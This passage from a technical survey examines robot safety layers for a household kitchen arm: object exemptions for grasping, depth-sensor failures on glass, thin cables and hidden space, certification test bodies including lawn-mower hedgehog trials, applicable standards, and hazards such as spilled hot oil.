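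With all these measures, the shield cut the share of simulated episodes with a violation from 52.6 to 6.1 percent for a policy already trained on safe demonstrations. On a real arm that moved a carrot past an added obstacle, all 20 attempts succeeded without contact, compared with none of 20 without the shield. These experiments tested the whole shield, so they don't show how much the narrower exemptions contributed.

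An exemption can also last for less time. KNOWS updates its target at every step, so the mug's destination remains an obstacle until the policy's attention shifts there. A filter like VLPSA could be stricter and exempt only the cells that were occupied when the detector drew the box. A paw that arrived later would fill new cells and count as an obstacle, though the software would have to tolerate some flicker in the cells at the mug's edges.

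### Exemption by grasp geometry

To pick up a mug, the fingers need to touch only a few square centimetres of it, so the safety layer can exempt a place for the hand instead of a whole object. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) marks the cells where the hand should end up as the goal and every cell that would bring the arm into the clutter as unsafe. The planner then checks the complete motion before the robot starts. In one reported trial, the robot grasped an object on a cluttered table without a collision. In another, it pressed a lift button, a small goal area on a wall. These single trials show only that the method can work.

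*Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (2026) generates 1,000 possible grasps and compares the gripper's shape in each one with the measured points around the target. It rejects any grasp that would put a finger through a nearby object, such as a carafe, without needing to identify that object. The system still has to find the right target from a description, but misidentifying nearby objects matters less.

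Such a check can miss collisions. *graspit-py* (2026), a programming interface for grasp planning, lets the user specify which part of an object the hand may touch and draw keep-out boxes around it. Its keep-out test looks only at the corner points of the hand's surface model, so a finger can cross a thin box, such as one around a cable, undetected unless the user adds a check for that. The program also tests whether each grasp still holds when the object is slightly displaced, but it applies the keep-out test only to the original position. A grasp can therefore pass even though a small error in the mug's position would push a finger into the carafe.

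### Keeping the force limit

The filter can lift the distance rule in the exempted region while another layer still limits speed and force. Under Thumm and colleagues' energy limits, an arm that might strike any body part with a tool of any shape may move at about 0.10 m/s. At that speed, a 60 cm reach takes six seconds. If the limit applies only to the last 10 cm before the mug, that stretch takes one second, a short delay for protecting a paw that gets in the way.

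The gripper needs its own force limit, because limiting the arm's speed doesn't limit how hard the fingers close. VLPSA's filter changes the arm's motion but sets no force limit inside a cleared box. Soft fingers help, and the arm in the banana experiment had fingers that bend around what they grip. The carafe could still tip over, because that takes only about 2 N, far below any limit meant for people.

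A force limit is also unsuitable when the exempted object is dangerous. Agarwal restricts his shield to hazards that the robot should never touch and says tasks that involve touching the hazard need other constraints. If someone asks the kitchen arm for a knife, exempting the knife lets the arm grasp it but adds no rule about where the blade may point.

### Asking a person

A person could check the proposed exemption on a screen and approve it before the arm moves. People would easily notice if a box around the mug also covered the carafe, and approval adds only a few seconds to a task that someone has just requested. This approach suits fetching one object better than clearing a table, where every object and every spot to place one needs its own approval.

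An approval can also be out of date by the time the robot grasps the object. In the banana experiment, the software rebuilt the map 40 times a second, so if approval comes three seconds before the grasp, the map has been rebuilt 120 times since. If the cat puts its paw beside the mug in that time, the approved region covers the paw too, unless the software cancels the exemption as soon as something new appears in the region.

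## What do the sensors fail to see?

A safety layer that doesn't recognize objects still has to measure their surfaces to avoid them. In simulation, Wilkinson and colleagues gave VLPSA noise-free depth data, and the arm still collided in 8.8 percent of episodes. One cause they name is that perception "cannot protect against obstacles that are never observed". The others are held objects that slip in the gripper and a quirk of the simulator's contact physics. Sensing is harder on a real counter, because depth sensors rely on light, and glass, polished metal and thin cables return little of it in usable form.

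### Why some surfaces give no depth or the wrong depth

Stereo cameras photograph a scene from two positions a known distance b apart. Software finds the same spot in both images and measures its shift s in pixels. With a focal length of f pixels, the distance to the spot is

z = f·b / s

A stereo camera calculates distance from how far a point shifts between its two images. If the focal length is 600 pixels and the lenses are 10 cm apart, a shift of 60 pixels means 1 m. Suppose a glass carafe stands at 1 m and the wall tiles behind it are at 1.5 m. The software can't find points to match on clear glass, so it matches the tiles instead, finds a shift of about 40 pixels and reports 1.5 m. According to *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019), stereo also yields fewer measurements on plain surfaces and in dim light.

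Many depth cameras project an infrared pattern onto the scene and view it with two cameras. Structured-light cameras replace one of the two cameras with the projector. Glass remains a problem for both designs because the pattern reflects away or refracts through the object and may never reach the cameras, as *Domain Randomization-Enhanced Depth Simulation and Restoration* (2022) explains. *Dex-NeRF* (2021) reports that turning the projector of an Intel RealSense, a common depth camera in robotics, on or off made no visible difference on transparent objects.

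Time-of-flight cameras and laser scanners detect a surface only when their own light returns to them. Most rays that hit a glass pane bounce off at an angle and miss the sensor, so the pane looks like empty space. However, *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) reports that when the sensor faces the pane almost squarely, a small bright speckle comes back with the correct distance.

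| Surface | What happens to the light | Typical reading | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | Passes through or glances off | The wall behind, or nothing | Carafe |
| Mirror-like | Reflects in one direction | Nothing, or a reflected object that seems to lie behind the surface | Steel kettle |
| Very dark | Mostly absorbed | Nothing, or a noisy distance | Cast-iron pan |
| Thin | Only part of a pixel or beam hits it | The background, or a point between the two | Charging cable |
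| Soft or translucent | Enters, scatters inside and returns late | Slightly too far, with time-of-flight | Candle, sponge |

*MAROON* (Wirth, Bräunig and colleagues, 2024) compared four depth sensors on household objects and found this kind of scattering in partly transparent materials. Time-of-flight sensors halve the round trip to get distance, so each extra 2 cm of path inside the material adds 1 cm to the measured distance. Cat fur may cause a similar, smaller error.

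*Robotic Perception of Transparent Objects* (2023) distinguishes missing depth from background depth, in which the sensor measures whatever is behind the object. Background depth is worse for a safety layer. A missing reading leaves the map unchanged, but a reading of the tiles behind the glass counts as evidence that the space in front of them is empty. In the earlier occupancy map example, a hit added 0.85 to a cell's log-odds and a pass subtracted 0.4. With those values, the carafe stays on the map only if the sensor measures the glass at least once for every two times it measures the tiles. The resulting depth image may look normal. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a study of scenes with mirrors, warns that a depth map can look plausible in each small area and still put objects in the wrong place.

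### How large the errors are

*Kinect Range Sensing* (2015) reports a test with diluted milk in which more than 90 percent of a depth camera's pixels became invalid once the milk content fell below 3.12 percent. In *StereoPolicy* (2026), a glass cup partly or completely disappeared from the depth video while a robot was lifting it.

*Robo3R* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors affect robot performance. The robots planned paths around obstacles and grasped objects, using either a RealSense camera or a trained model that reconstructs the scene from colour images.

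| Task | Depth camera | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid ordinary obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Avoid transparent or reflective obstacles | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Avoid thin obstacles | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp ordinary objects | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Grasp transparent or reflective objects | 7 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Grasp small objects | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The avoidance tests are small, and a gap as large as the one for thin obstacles would arise by chance about one time in twelve even if the two methods were equally good. But the depth camera did worse on every difficult category, as expected from the physics.

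### A 5 mm cable in 1 cm and 3 cm cells

Suppose the charging cable is 5 mm thick and hangs 20 cm in front of a cupboard door. If a camera has a 90-degree view and is 640 pixels across, each pixel covers about 3 mm at a distance of 1 m, so the cable is only one or two pixels wide. Yang and colleagues found that their depth camera failed on objects 1.5 mm wide, which also covered one or two pixels.

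Even if the camera measures the cable perfectly, the cable can disappear from the map. Seen from the front, it fills half the width of a 1 cm cell, so half the readings through that cell hit the cable and half miss it. The average change in log-odds is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.23 per reading, and the cell soon counts as occupied. In a 3 cm cell, the cable fills only a sixth of the width, so the average change is −0.19 and the map erases the cable. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) and *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) describe arms that rely on even larger cells, 5 cm wide.

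VLPSA's map avoids this loss because it clears a cell only if all the neighbouring readings lie well behind it, so a single reading of the cable keeps the cell from being cleared. The cable then appears on the coarse map as an obstacle 3 cm thick, or 6 cm if it straddles two cells, which leaves the arm less room to move.

Noise filtering can remove the cable's points before they reach the map. *Real Time Collision Avoidance with GPU-Computed Distance Maps* (2024) describes a common filter that compares each point's distance to its neighbours and discards isolated points. Suppose the camera returns only four points on the cable, 3 cm apart, and the filter averages the distance to the ten nearest neighbours. Each cable point has three neighbours on the cable and seven on the door at least 20 cm away, so its average distance is at least 15 cm, compared with about 5 mm for a point on the door.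 The filter therefore discards all four cable points. Turning the filter off would let stray readings stop the arm.

A better sensor can detect much thinner objects. According to heise's *Chinese drone autonomously avoids obstacles at 72 km/h*, the drone's laser scanner can detect power cables as thin as 2.5 mm. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025), the study behind the article, reports flights at more than 20 m/s that avoided thin obstacles. But a power line in open air is easier to separate from its background than a cable lying on a counter, because the cable's 5 mm height can be lost in the sensor's noise. In *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025), a system that projects a line of light about 50 cm from a mobile robot detected tools and body parts but occasionally missed rubber bands and narrow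 zip ties.

### Space that no sensor has measured

A camera measures only the nearest surface along each ray. An object of width w at distance d from the camera hides a strip of width w·D/d at a farther distance D. A forearm 12 cm thick and 50 cm from the camera therefore hides a strip 36 cm wide at 1.5 m, which is wide enough to hide a cat.

The drone controller in *OA-MPPI* (2026) labels each cell of its map as occupied, known to be free or unknown. A map with only a threshold can't label a cell as unknown. If the threshold is 80 percent, a cell that no ray has reached counts as free, because its probability of being occupied stays at 50 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues' map also marks cells as occupied only above a threshold, so it probably treats unmeasured space as free too.

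| Rule for unmeasured cells | What it protects | What it costs in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as free | Nothing that is hidden | The arm can swing into a cat behind the pan |
| Count them as occupied | Everything that is hidden | The far finger cannot reach behind the mug |
| Count them as occupied only below a measured surface | Hollows under rims and overhangs | The arm cannot use the counter under a wall cupboard |
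| Keep away from the edges of hidden space | Whatever emerges, up to an assumed speed | The arm slows down or detours around every large object |

*FLAP* (2026) describes the same trade-off for moving vehicles, where counting unknown space as free can lead to collisions and counting it as occupied can trap the vehicle in dead ends. With an arm, there is the added difficulty that the space it hides from the camera begins at its own surface. If hidden cells counted as occupied, the arm would always be touching an obstacle, and a barrier filter might find no permitted motion. A second camera on the other side covers most of this hidden space.

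The other two rules in the table are compromises. *UniManip* (2026) uses the rule about space below measured surfaces for an arm with a single camera, for example to keep the gripper out of the hidden hollow under a basket's rim. *OA-MPPI* finds the boundary between free and unknown space behind each obstacle, where something hidden could first emerge. It puts a keep-out zone around the nearest boundary point and enlarges it for later moments in its three-second plan. To cover a hidden person walking at 1.6 m/s, the zone has to reach 80 cm after half a second.

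*OcclusionCBF* (2026) combines a prediction of how hidden objects might move with a barrier function and a proof of safety. The proof covers only the motions that the prediction includes. If the prediction assumes walking speed, the proof does not cover a cat that bolts out from behind a pan at 5 m/s.

A robot can also be allowed to hit hidden things. In *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025), an arm detects each contact, backs away, marks the place on its map and plans a new path. That works for a solid shelf, but the carafe could fall at the first touch.

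### Old maps and fast obstacles

Hidden space can also look free because a sensor measured it earlier. A cell keeps its old value until a new reading arrives. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) describes how, when a robot pushes a large object, an obstacle may enter an area that the object now hides while the robot still treats that area as safe.

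The software could let old readings expire, but it would have to do so within a fraction of a second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s reaches the middle of the 36 cm strip behind the forearm in about 0.11 seconds, and a cat running at 5 m/s gets there in less than 0.04 seconds. If readings expired that fast, the map would treat the strip as unknown almost as soon as the arm hid it.

The robot's information about space in full view can also be out of date. In the banana experiment, the barrier could be 25 ms old. Each laser scanner delivered only 20 scans a second, which adds up to another 50 ms for a surface that only a scanner can measure. In the combined 75 ms, a walking person covers 12 cm and the running cat 38 cm. Wilkinson and colleagues state that this position error grows in proportion to the obstacle's speed.

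Noise filtering makes fast objects harder to detect. If a cell needs hits from two consecutive scans to count as occupied, a surface moving straight towards the scanner stays in a 1 cm cell long enough only below about 0.2 m/s. A hand at 0.5 m/s moves 2.5 cm between scans, so each cell gets one hit and the map might not register the hand until it slows down. Counting every laser point as a separate hit solves this, but then a small cluster of stray points also creates an obstacle. Larger cells also help with fast surfaces but are worse for detecting the cable.

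The map's range is another limit. The walking robot in *From Perception to Assistance* maps only the area within 1.5 m of its cameras, and it updates that map more slowly than its control loop runs. The running cat would cross 1.5 m in 0.3 seconds.

### Adding other sensors

Radar can detect glass that light passes through. *GlassFormer* (Grover, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines a 60 GHz radar with a depth camera. It marks a pixel as possible glass if the camera has no reading there or measures a surface much farther away than the radar does. This comparison does not depend on what the object is.

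The radar measures distances only beyond 30 cm and only for a whole 40-degree cone, which is 73 cm wide at 1 m. A trained network then has to find the outline of the glass. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the network's outline and the true one was 0.88 in the main test, with or without radar. In low light it was 0.59 with radar and 0.49 without.

Wirth and colleagues give the general limit on a sensor's sharpness. The smallest angle it can resolve is

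ω = 1.22·λ / L

where λ is the wavelength and L the width of the antenna or lens. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so an antenna 10 cm wide resolves 0.061 radians, or about 6 cm at 1 m. Such a radar could detect the carafe but could hardly separate the cable from the edge of the counter. Millimetre waves also pass through fabric, so a radar might miss a towel.

Ultrasound also detects glass, but its echoes from thin objects are weak. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that used ultrasound and a trained noise filter to fly among poles and boards. The drone succeeded in 17 of 21 trials, but the thinnest obstacle was 1.5 cm thick, three times the thickness of the cable.

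How the software combines sensor readings matters as much as which sensors the robot has. If radar detects a glass carafe but two cameras measure the distance to the tiles behind it, a map that adds up all the readings may still mark the carafe's cells as free. A more cautious map keeps any near surface that at least one sensor detects, but it also contains more false obstacles.

Proximity sensors on the arm help mainly by covering areas that an external camera can't see. Escaida Navarro and colleagues explain that a person who comes within about 50 cm of a robot increasingly blocks the camera's view, and that sensors on the robot's surface can cover this gap. Sensors on the back of the forearm would face the strip that the forearm hides. They need to keep measuring until contact, and some work only within 10 cm. The arm covers that distance in one second at 0.10 m/s, but in 0.2 seconds at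 0.5 m/s. Optical sensors on the arm have the same trouble with glass as a camera, and capacitive sensors respond weakly to it.

### Filling the gaps with a trained model

Depth completion uses a neural network to predict the missing or false parts of a depth image from the colour image and the remaining readings. In *MIR-Depth*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on images of transparent objects. Its average error on transparent objects in other images from the same dataset was 6.8 mm. Two conventional completion methods were off by about 38 mm, probably because they rely on the sensor's readings even where those are wrong.

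The network also had lower errors than the methods it was compared with on four datasets that were not used to train it. But Fu and colleagues warn that the kind of first estimate it starts from can be off by a few millimetres at a thin rim and by tens of centimetres where the glass bends light strongly. If the network failed to correct an error that large, the arm could hit the carafe despite a 2 cm margin. The network also needs a mask that outlines the transparent object. In a kitchen, another model would have to supply that mask, and if it missed the carafe, the network would have no outline showing where to apply its correction.

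Other models fail on glass in similar ways. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) reports that depth predictions on transparent objects fluctuate between the object's surface and what lies behind it. In *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), the model sometimes predicted the background instead of the pane, and in other cases false sensor readings on a large pane spoiled the correction. In *Depth-Guided Video Object Counting in Crowded Scenes* (2026), neither measured nor predicted depth was reliable for drinks cabinets with glass doors.

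Depth completion therefore brings back some of the blind spots of recognition, even though its output contains no labels. A detector fails on objects outside its list, and a completion network is probably less accurate on objects and scenes unlike its training data. The same applies to models that infer hidden shapes, which Wilkinson and colleagues suggest for handling occlusion. Danielczuk and colleagues' collision checker already estimates collisions with the hidden parts of objects. It can make a plausible estimate of the far side of a mug from the near side, but it can't tell from the mug whether a cat is sitting behind it.

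The risk is greatest when a model replaces the depth sensor, as Yang and colleagues propose, because then nothing measures depth directly. It is safer to let the model add surfaces to the map but never remove any that a sensor has measured. If the model misses the carafe, the arm is no more likely to hit it than with the sensor alone. If the model predicts a surface where there is none, the arm stops or takes a detour.

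## On which bodies were these protections tested, and what happened with others?

To certify a protective device, a test laboratory checks whether it responds to a few prescribed objects or, in some cases, to a test person. These have to represent everyone who might come near the machine. A device that doesn't recognize objects can pass these tests and still fail to protect someone of a different height, weight or posture.

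### Cylinders in place of people

Driverless industrial trucks, which carry goods through factories and warehouses, typically rely for safety control on sensors that detect stationary test pieces representing humans, according to the US standards organization ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017). The US safety standard for these trucks, B56.5, has three such pieces, and ASTM (2022) lists what each represents. The older European standard EN 1525 has cylinders of the same size and also limits how hard the truck's bumper may press on them.

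| Test piece | Size | What it represents | Highest force under EN 1525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal cylinder | 200 mm across, 600 mm long | Torso | 750 N |
| Vertical cylinder | 70 mm across, 400 mm high | Standing leg | 250 N |
| Flat plate | | Highly reflective obstacle | |

The 750 N is more than two and a half times the 280 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief blow to the chest. ISO 3691-4, the international standard that now covers these trucks, also has clauses on detecting people in the truck's path and on testing that detection, according to the contents list of ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2020).

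Both cylinders are at least 20 cm high as placed on the floor. A laser scanner mounted 15 cm above the floor would detect them but miss a sleeping cat, which may be only 12 cm high. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles* that the B56.5 committee considered adding a fourth test piece with a human form.

ASTM's own set for testing these vehicles adds ordinary objects to the three pieces, including a pallet, a ladder, a chair, a cable cover, a hospital drip stand and the tines of a forklift. ASTM included only features that had already interrupted vehicles in use, and it does not claim the set is complete.

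### A test with a live person

For systems that recognize people, the tests use a real person. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) covers cameras that warn the operators of construction and farm machines. The test person must be between 1.50 and 1.90 m tall. They stand or kneel in at least 20 positions, with and without a helmet and high-visibility vest, and then stand in at least 10 more with about a third of the body hidden. The system must detect them every time, and its detection time may not exceed 300 ms.

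The test also checks for false alarms. The system must never count a cylinder 40 to 50 cm wide and 80 to 100 cm high as a person, even when the tester covers it in high-visibility colours. A label-free sensor, by contrast, has to respond to a cylinder. The test cylinder is about as tall as a two- or three-year-old child.

The test doesn't include children or people lying down. If the system also recognizes animals, the operator must be able to switch that function off. This may suit a building site, where too many warnings could lead operators to ignore them all. But a kitchen robot whose system passed this test could still miss a toddler or a cat.

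### What a robotic lawn mower has to detect

Robotic lawn mowers have worked around homes for years with protections that don't rely on recognizing objects. They detect obstacles by bumping into them, and they stop their blades when lifted or tilted. SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of an amendment to the European mower standard, sets several requirements.

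- The mower may hit an obstacle with at most 5 J of kinetic energy. The force may reach 260 N in the first half second and 130 N after that.
- Once the obstruction sensor responds, the wheels must stop before the nearest blade reaches the point of contact. The time allowed is t = D/v, where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the circle that the blades sweep, and v is its speed. At 0.38 m/s and with D = 10 cm, the mower has 0.26 seconds.
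- When a lift or tilt sensor responds, the blades must stop within 2 seconds.
- Testers push a foot-shaped probe towards the blades from all sides, with a horizontal force of up to 20 N.

The force limits match the ISO/TS 15066 values for the lower leg. The 5 J energy limit is about three times the 1.6 J that the specification lists for the chest, so the bumper has to absorb much of the impact. It must compress by at least 1.9 cm to absorb 5 J without exceeding 260 N.

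The foot probe at first represented only an adult. IEC (2017), the international body for electrical standards, added a probe for a standing child. CENELEC, its European counterpart, then added an extra children's test in *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2018). The keywords of CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020) include a test for the foot of a kneeling child. The British committee did not find the standard strict enough. It voted against the standard and considered the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates excessive, according to the foreword of BSI (2018).

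A manufacturer may add a non-contact sensor that slows the mower before it hits something. The sensor must respond to a cylinder 70 mm wide and 400 mm high, the same size as the leg in the truck test. The cylinder matches the background in colour and the air in temperature, so the sensor can't rely on contrast or body heat, but it can rely on height. CENELEC's draft *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2023) defines an obstruction sensor as one that senses "a person or obstruction", which includes a hedgehog. An adult hedgehog, however, is only about 10 cm tall, a quarter of the cylinder's height.

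### Eighteen mowers and a set of dead hedgehogs

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues tested 18 mower models on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They chose 70 carcasses without visible injuries and sorted them into four weight classes, from dependent young under 200 g to adults of 900 g or more. In 216 tests, each mower drove at one carcass from each class in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and upright, facing the mower.

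The researchers graded each collision. A mower that turned away without touching the hedgehog carcass would have scored 0, but every mower touched it, including four models with ultrasonic sensors and one with a camera. The better mowers nudged or flipped the carcass and then changed direction. Others drove onto it, and their blades stopped, left the skin intact, or cut it. The injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs, disembowelment and one partial decapitation.

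No mower detected the young animals under 200 g. In 36 of the 54 tests with them, the mower passed over the animal without visibly injuring it because the body lay below the blades. The blades were at their highest setting to protect the grass, so a lower setting might have caused more injuries. The table covers the other 180 tests.

| Mowers | Tests | Drove onto the carcass | Injured it with the blades |
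|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 180 | 41% | 25% |
| Fixed blades | 50 | 72% | 54% |
| Pivoting blades, which fold away on hitting something hard | 130 | 28% | 14% |
| Ultrasonic sensors | 39 | 26% | 13% |
| Camera | 11 | 36% | 27% |
| Separate collision sensor | 80 | 44% | 39% |
| Collision detection from wheel motor current | 100 | 38% | 14% |

The results varied between models, even from the same manufacturer. One Honda mower injured the hedgehog carcass in 8 of 9 tests and another in none of 12. Both types of blade were on sale in Europe, and Rasmussen and colleagues describe the tilt, lift or obstruction sensors that stop the blades as mandatory. Mowers that met the same rules were therefore not equally safe for hedgehogs.

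The apparently large difference between blade types is uncertain because the statistical tests treated all collisions as independent, although up to 12 came from the same machine, and only five models had fixed blades. All the ultrasonic models also had pivoting blades, which the researchers suggest may explain their better results. For the same reason, the table doesn't prove that motor current detects a collision better than a separate sensor. There were too few tests to compare weights and positions separately.

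### A second round, and live animals

*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 models, some of them new. It used hedgehog carcasses of 250 to 600 g, the weight range that had given the most varied results before, and increased the number of positions to six. The mowers drove over a coconut mat, the surface that the European standard recommends for its tests, with the blades set to the height recommended for each product.

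Seven of the models had ultrasonic or radar sensors. A mower turned away before contact only once in all the tests. When the researchers repeated that test, the mower drove onto the carcass. They suspect that it had detected something larger in the background the first time, such as their camera.

They then analysed the 147 second-round tests in which they had measured the carcass's height and circumference, allowing for differences between mower models. The animal's height had a clear effect, but none of the mowers' technical features did, including the type of blade. The risk of injury rose up to a height of about 7 cm and then fell, and height predicted injury better than weight or circumference. One likely explanation is that the blades pass over the lowest bodies, while the tallest ones push against the front of the mower or lift it enough to trigger a sensor. Bodies of medium height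 may be tall enough for the blades to hit but too low to trigger a sensor. In the combined data from both rounds, position mattered little, although hedgehogs standing at an angle to the mower seemed somewhat more likely to be hurt.

Live hedgehogs often freeze when they sense danger, and a sensor that responds only to moving things would miss a frozen hedgehog. Others might get out of the way. Rasmussen and colleagues note that hedgehogs can run at up to 50 m per minute, while Husqvarna's mowers reach 21 to 39 m per minute, depending on the model. *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) tested the responses of 50 live hedgehogs to a mower without blades, which drove towards them at 0.38 m/s and stopped half a metre away. They responded in seven different ways. In 43 percent of cases, the hedgehog stood upright with its snout tucked in, a posture that the carcass tests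 could not imitate properly.

The researchers propose adding a hedgehog test to the European mower standard. It would use two dummies, one 7 cm high and one at least 10 cm high, with 20 trials for each dummy in each of three standing positions, or 120 trials per mower. A single injury would mean failure, and a mower would earn a "safe" label only if it never drove onto a dummy. The large number of trials matters because a mower that injures nothing in 10 tests could still have a true injury rate of up to about 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 60 tests without an injury, that upper limit falls to about 5 percent.

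### What hedgehog carers found

Collision tests show what a mower can do to an animal but not how often it happens. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) uses data from hedgehog carers, who reported 370 animals with cuts over 16 months. Carers or vets euthanized 115 because of their injuries, another 60 died in care, and 120 survived. The outcome of the other 75 was unknown or still open. Among the animals with a known outcome, 59 percent died or were euthanized. Cuts to the head and belly were particularly dangerous. About 60 percent of the animals had wounds more than 12 hours old when found, and some of those wounds had already healed.

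Berger could not tell which tool had caused each cut, so she compared the days of the week. German noise rules ban most garden machines on Sundays, but robotic mowers are usually quiet enough to be exempt. If other machines had caused most of the injuries, there should have been fewer fresh cuts on Sundays. The number was not lower on Sundays, and the differences between days were not statistically significant. This is consistent with robotic mowers as a cause, but it is weak evidence because people also spend more time in their gardens at weekends and find more animals then. Trimmers and other tools probably caused some of the cuts, since 8.6 percent of the cases came from January to March, when few lawns need mowing.

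The reports came through a Facebook group, and many large rescue centres did not take part, so the number of cases doesn't measure how many hedgehogs mowers injure each year. Reported cases rose from 2022 to 2023, but the group started only in June 2022, so part of the rise may reflect better reporting.

### What carries over to the kitchen arm

A contact sensor triggers only if the object it touches resists with enough force. If friction on the lawn roughly equals the animal's weight, a 500 g hedgehog starts to slide at about 5 N and a 200 g one at about 2 N. A bumper that needs more force than that to trigger pushes the animal along without detecting it. Tests with the 20 N foot probe don't show this problem because a tester holds the probe in place. Pads on a robot arm have the same problem with light objects, such as the carafe that tips over at about 2 N.

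The hedgehog tests also show that two protections can both miss a small body. In the kitchen, a paw might be too low for one sensor and too light for another. Engineers could look for such cases by testing bodies of several heights and weights with every layer switched on, since testing each layer separately would not show how they work together.

The mower results are much less useful for estimating how often an arm would cause injuries. A mower has spinning blades and often works at night with nobody watching, whereas a kitchen arm usually has a blunt gripper and often works near the person who gave the instruction, who would probably notice an injured cat at once. The arm also has depth cameras. On a map with 1 cm cells, a hedgehog 7 cm high would be seven cells tall, so a barrier filter like VLPSA should avoid it without any special test if the cameras measure its spines correctly.

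Tests of the arms' own protections also used a narrow range of bodies. Thumm and colleagues used a pendulum that could be as heavy as a cat, but their energy limits are meant for people. Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter with boxes, spheres, a ball and a person, but no animals.

### Which rules apply in a home

Like ISO 10218, most of the standards described so far do not apply to a robot in a private kitchen. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks, excludes public zones and refers readers to ISO 13482:2014 (ISO, 2023).

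ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry things in a home. It mainly addresses hazards to people, but also covers domestic animals and property where appropriate. The 2014 edition predates today's learned policies, and ISO has drafted a revision for service robots in general.

| Rule | What it covers | Robot in a private kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Complete installations with industrial robots | Not covered |
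| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Not covered |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Covered if it is a mobile servant robot, less clear for a fixed arm |
| ISO 25785-1, due in 2028 | Industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids | Not covered, even if it is a humanoid |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Machinery sold in the EU | Covered unless it counts as an excluded household appliance |

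The last row could matter most for home robots because it is law and the others are standards. The Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive, which the European mower standard supports. The Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so a manufacturer would first have to determine whether a kitchen arm is such an appliance.

The Regulation also requires an independent body, not just the manufacturer, to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to learned safety systems built into a machine. The wording clearly covers software that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that no longer changes once the robot leaves the factory.

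A speed limit calculated from measured distance has no learned part and would not need this assessment, nor would a barrier filter on its own. But VLPSA uses a trained detector to decide where the filter stops protecting objects, and some systems use a trained network to fill in missing depth. If the Regulation covers networks that no longer change, an assessor could reasonably count the detector and the depth network as part of the safety function, even though the filter needs no labels.

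## Which harms can distance and force limits not prevent?

A robot can do harm without hitting anything or pressing hard. Robotics researchers often call such dangers semantic hazards because they come from what the objects are and how people use them. These hazards can exist even when the geometry of the scene looks safe.

### A pan of oil that stays within every limit

Suppose the kitchen arm is holding a pan 24 cm across, with hot oil 2 cm below the rim. If the pan tilts by 9.5 degrees, the oil reaches the rim and starts to spill. This tilt lowers one edge of the pan by only 2 cm, so if it takes a second, the edge moves at about 2 cm/s. No obstacle has to be nearby, and the load on the wrist barely changes until oil leaves the pan, so none of the four kinds of protection has anything to react to.

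A barrier filter could even cause the spill. If it only minimizes the change in joint speeds, it doesn't account for the pan's tilt, so when a cat approaches the elbow, the smallest correction may tilt the hand holding the pan.

Braking can spill the oil too. While the pan slows at a steady rate a, the oil's surface settles at an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is gravitational acceleration. The oil reaches the rim at a = 1.6 m/s². If the braking starts suddenly, the oil sloshes to about twice the steady angle, so the limit is closer to 0.8 m/s². The arm in the earlier separation example brakes at 2 m/s², which would probably spill the oil. Braking at 0.8 m/s² would increase its protective separation distance at 1 m/s from 1.90 m to about 3.5 m.

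An engineer could limit the tilt and acceleration of everything the arm carries without identifying any of it, but the arm would then move a dry sponge as carefully as it moves oil, and it could never pour anything.

### Carrying, touching and leaving things behind

The table sorts harms of this kind by what the robot does.

| What the robot does | Kitchen example | What distance and force sensors measure | What they leave out |
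|---|---|---|---|
| Carries something | Water above a laptop | Free space between the two | The cup is full and water ruins the laptop |
| Touches something gently | A lit burner, a box of medicine | A light contact | The burner is hot, the box holds drugs |
| Puts things together | A metal cup in a microwave | A successful placement | How the materials react |
| Leaves something behind | An open gas tap, a chair in front of the exit | Nothing unusual | What happens later |

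What a robot carries or spills can combine with other hazards. In one scenario from *EMBGuard* (2026), which develops guardrails for robots that plan their own tasks, the robot could spill water onto a power strip.

Harms from touching an object are difficult to prevent with distance limits because the filter has to exempt the object the robot is asked to handle. If a child asks for the medicine box, the request switches off the distance rule for that box. A temperature sensor could detect a hot burner without recognizing it, but no simple measurement distinguishes medicine from sweets.

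Delayed harm also depends on time, which a filter that checks only the next instant does not consider. *SPOC* (2026) tests whether planning software switches off appliances that could start a fire, or that use water, within a set number of steps. The benchmark has only five tests for each of its five hazard types, but its deadlines can reveal late actions that a collision count would miss.
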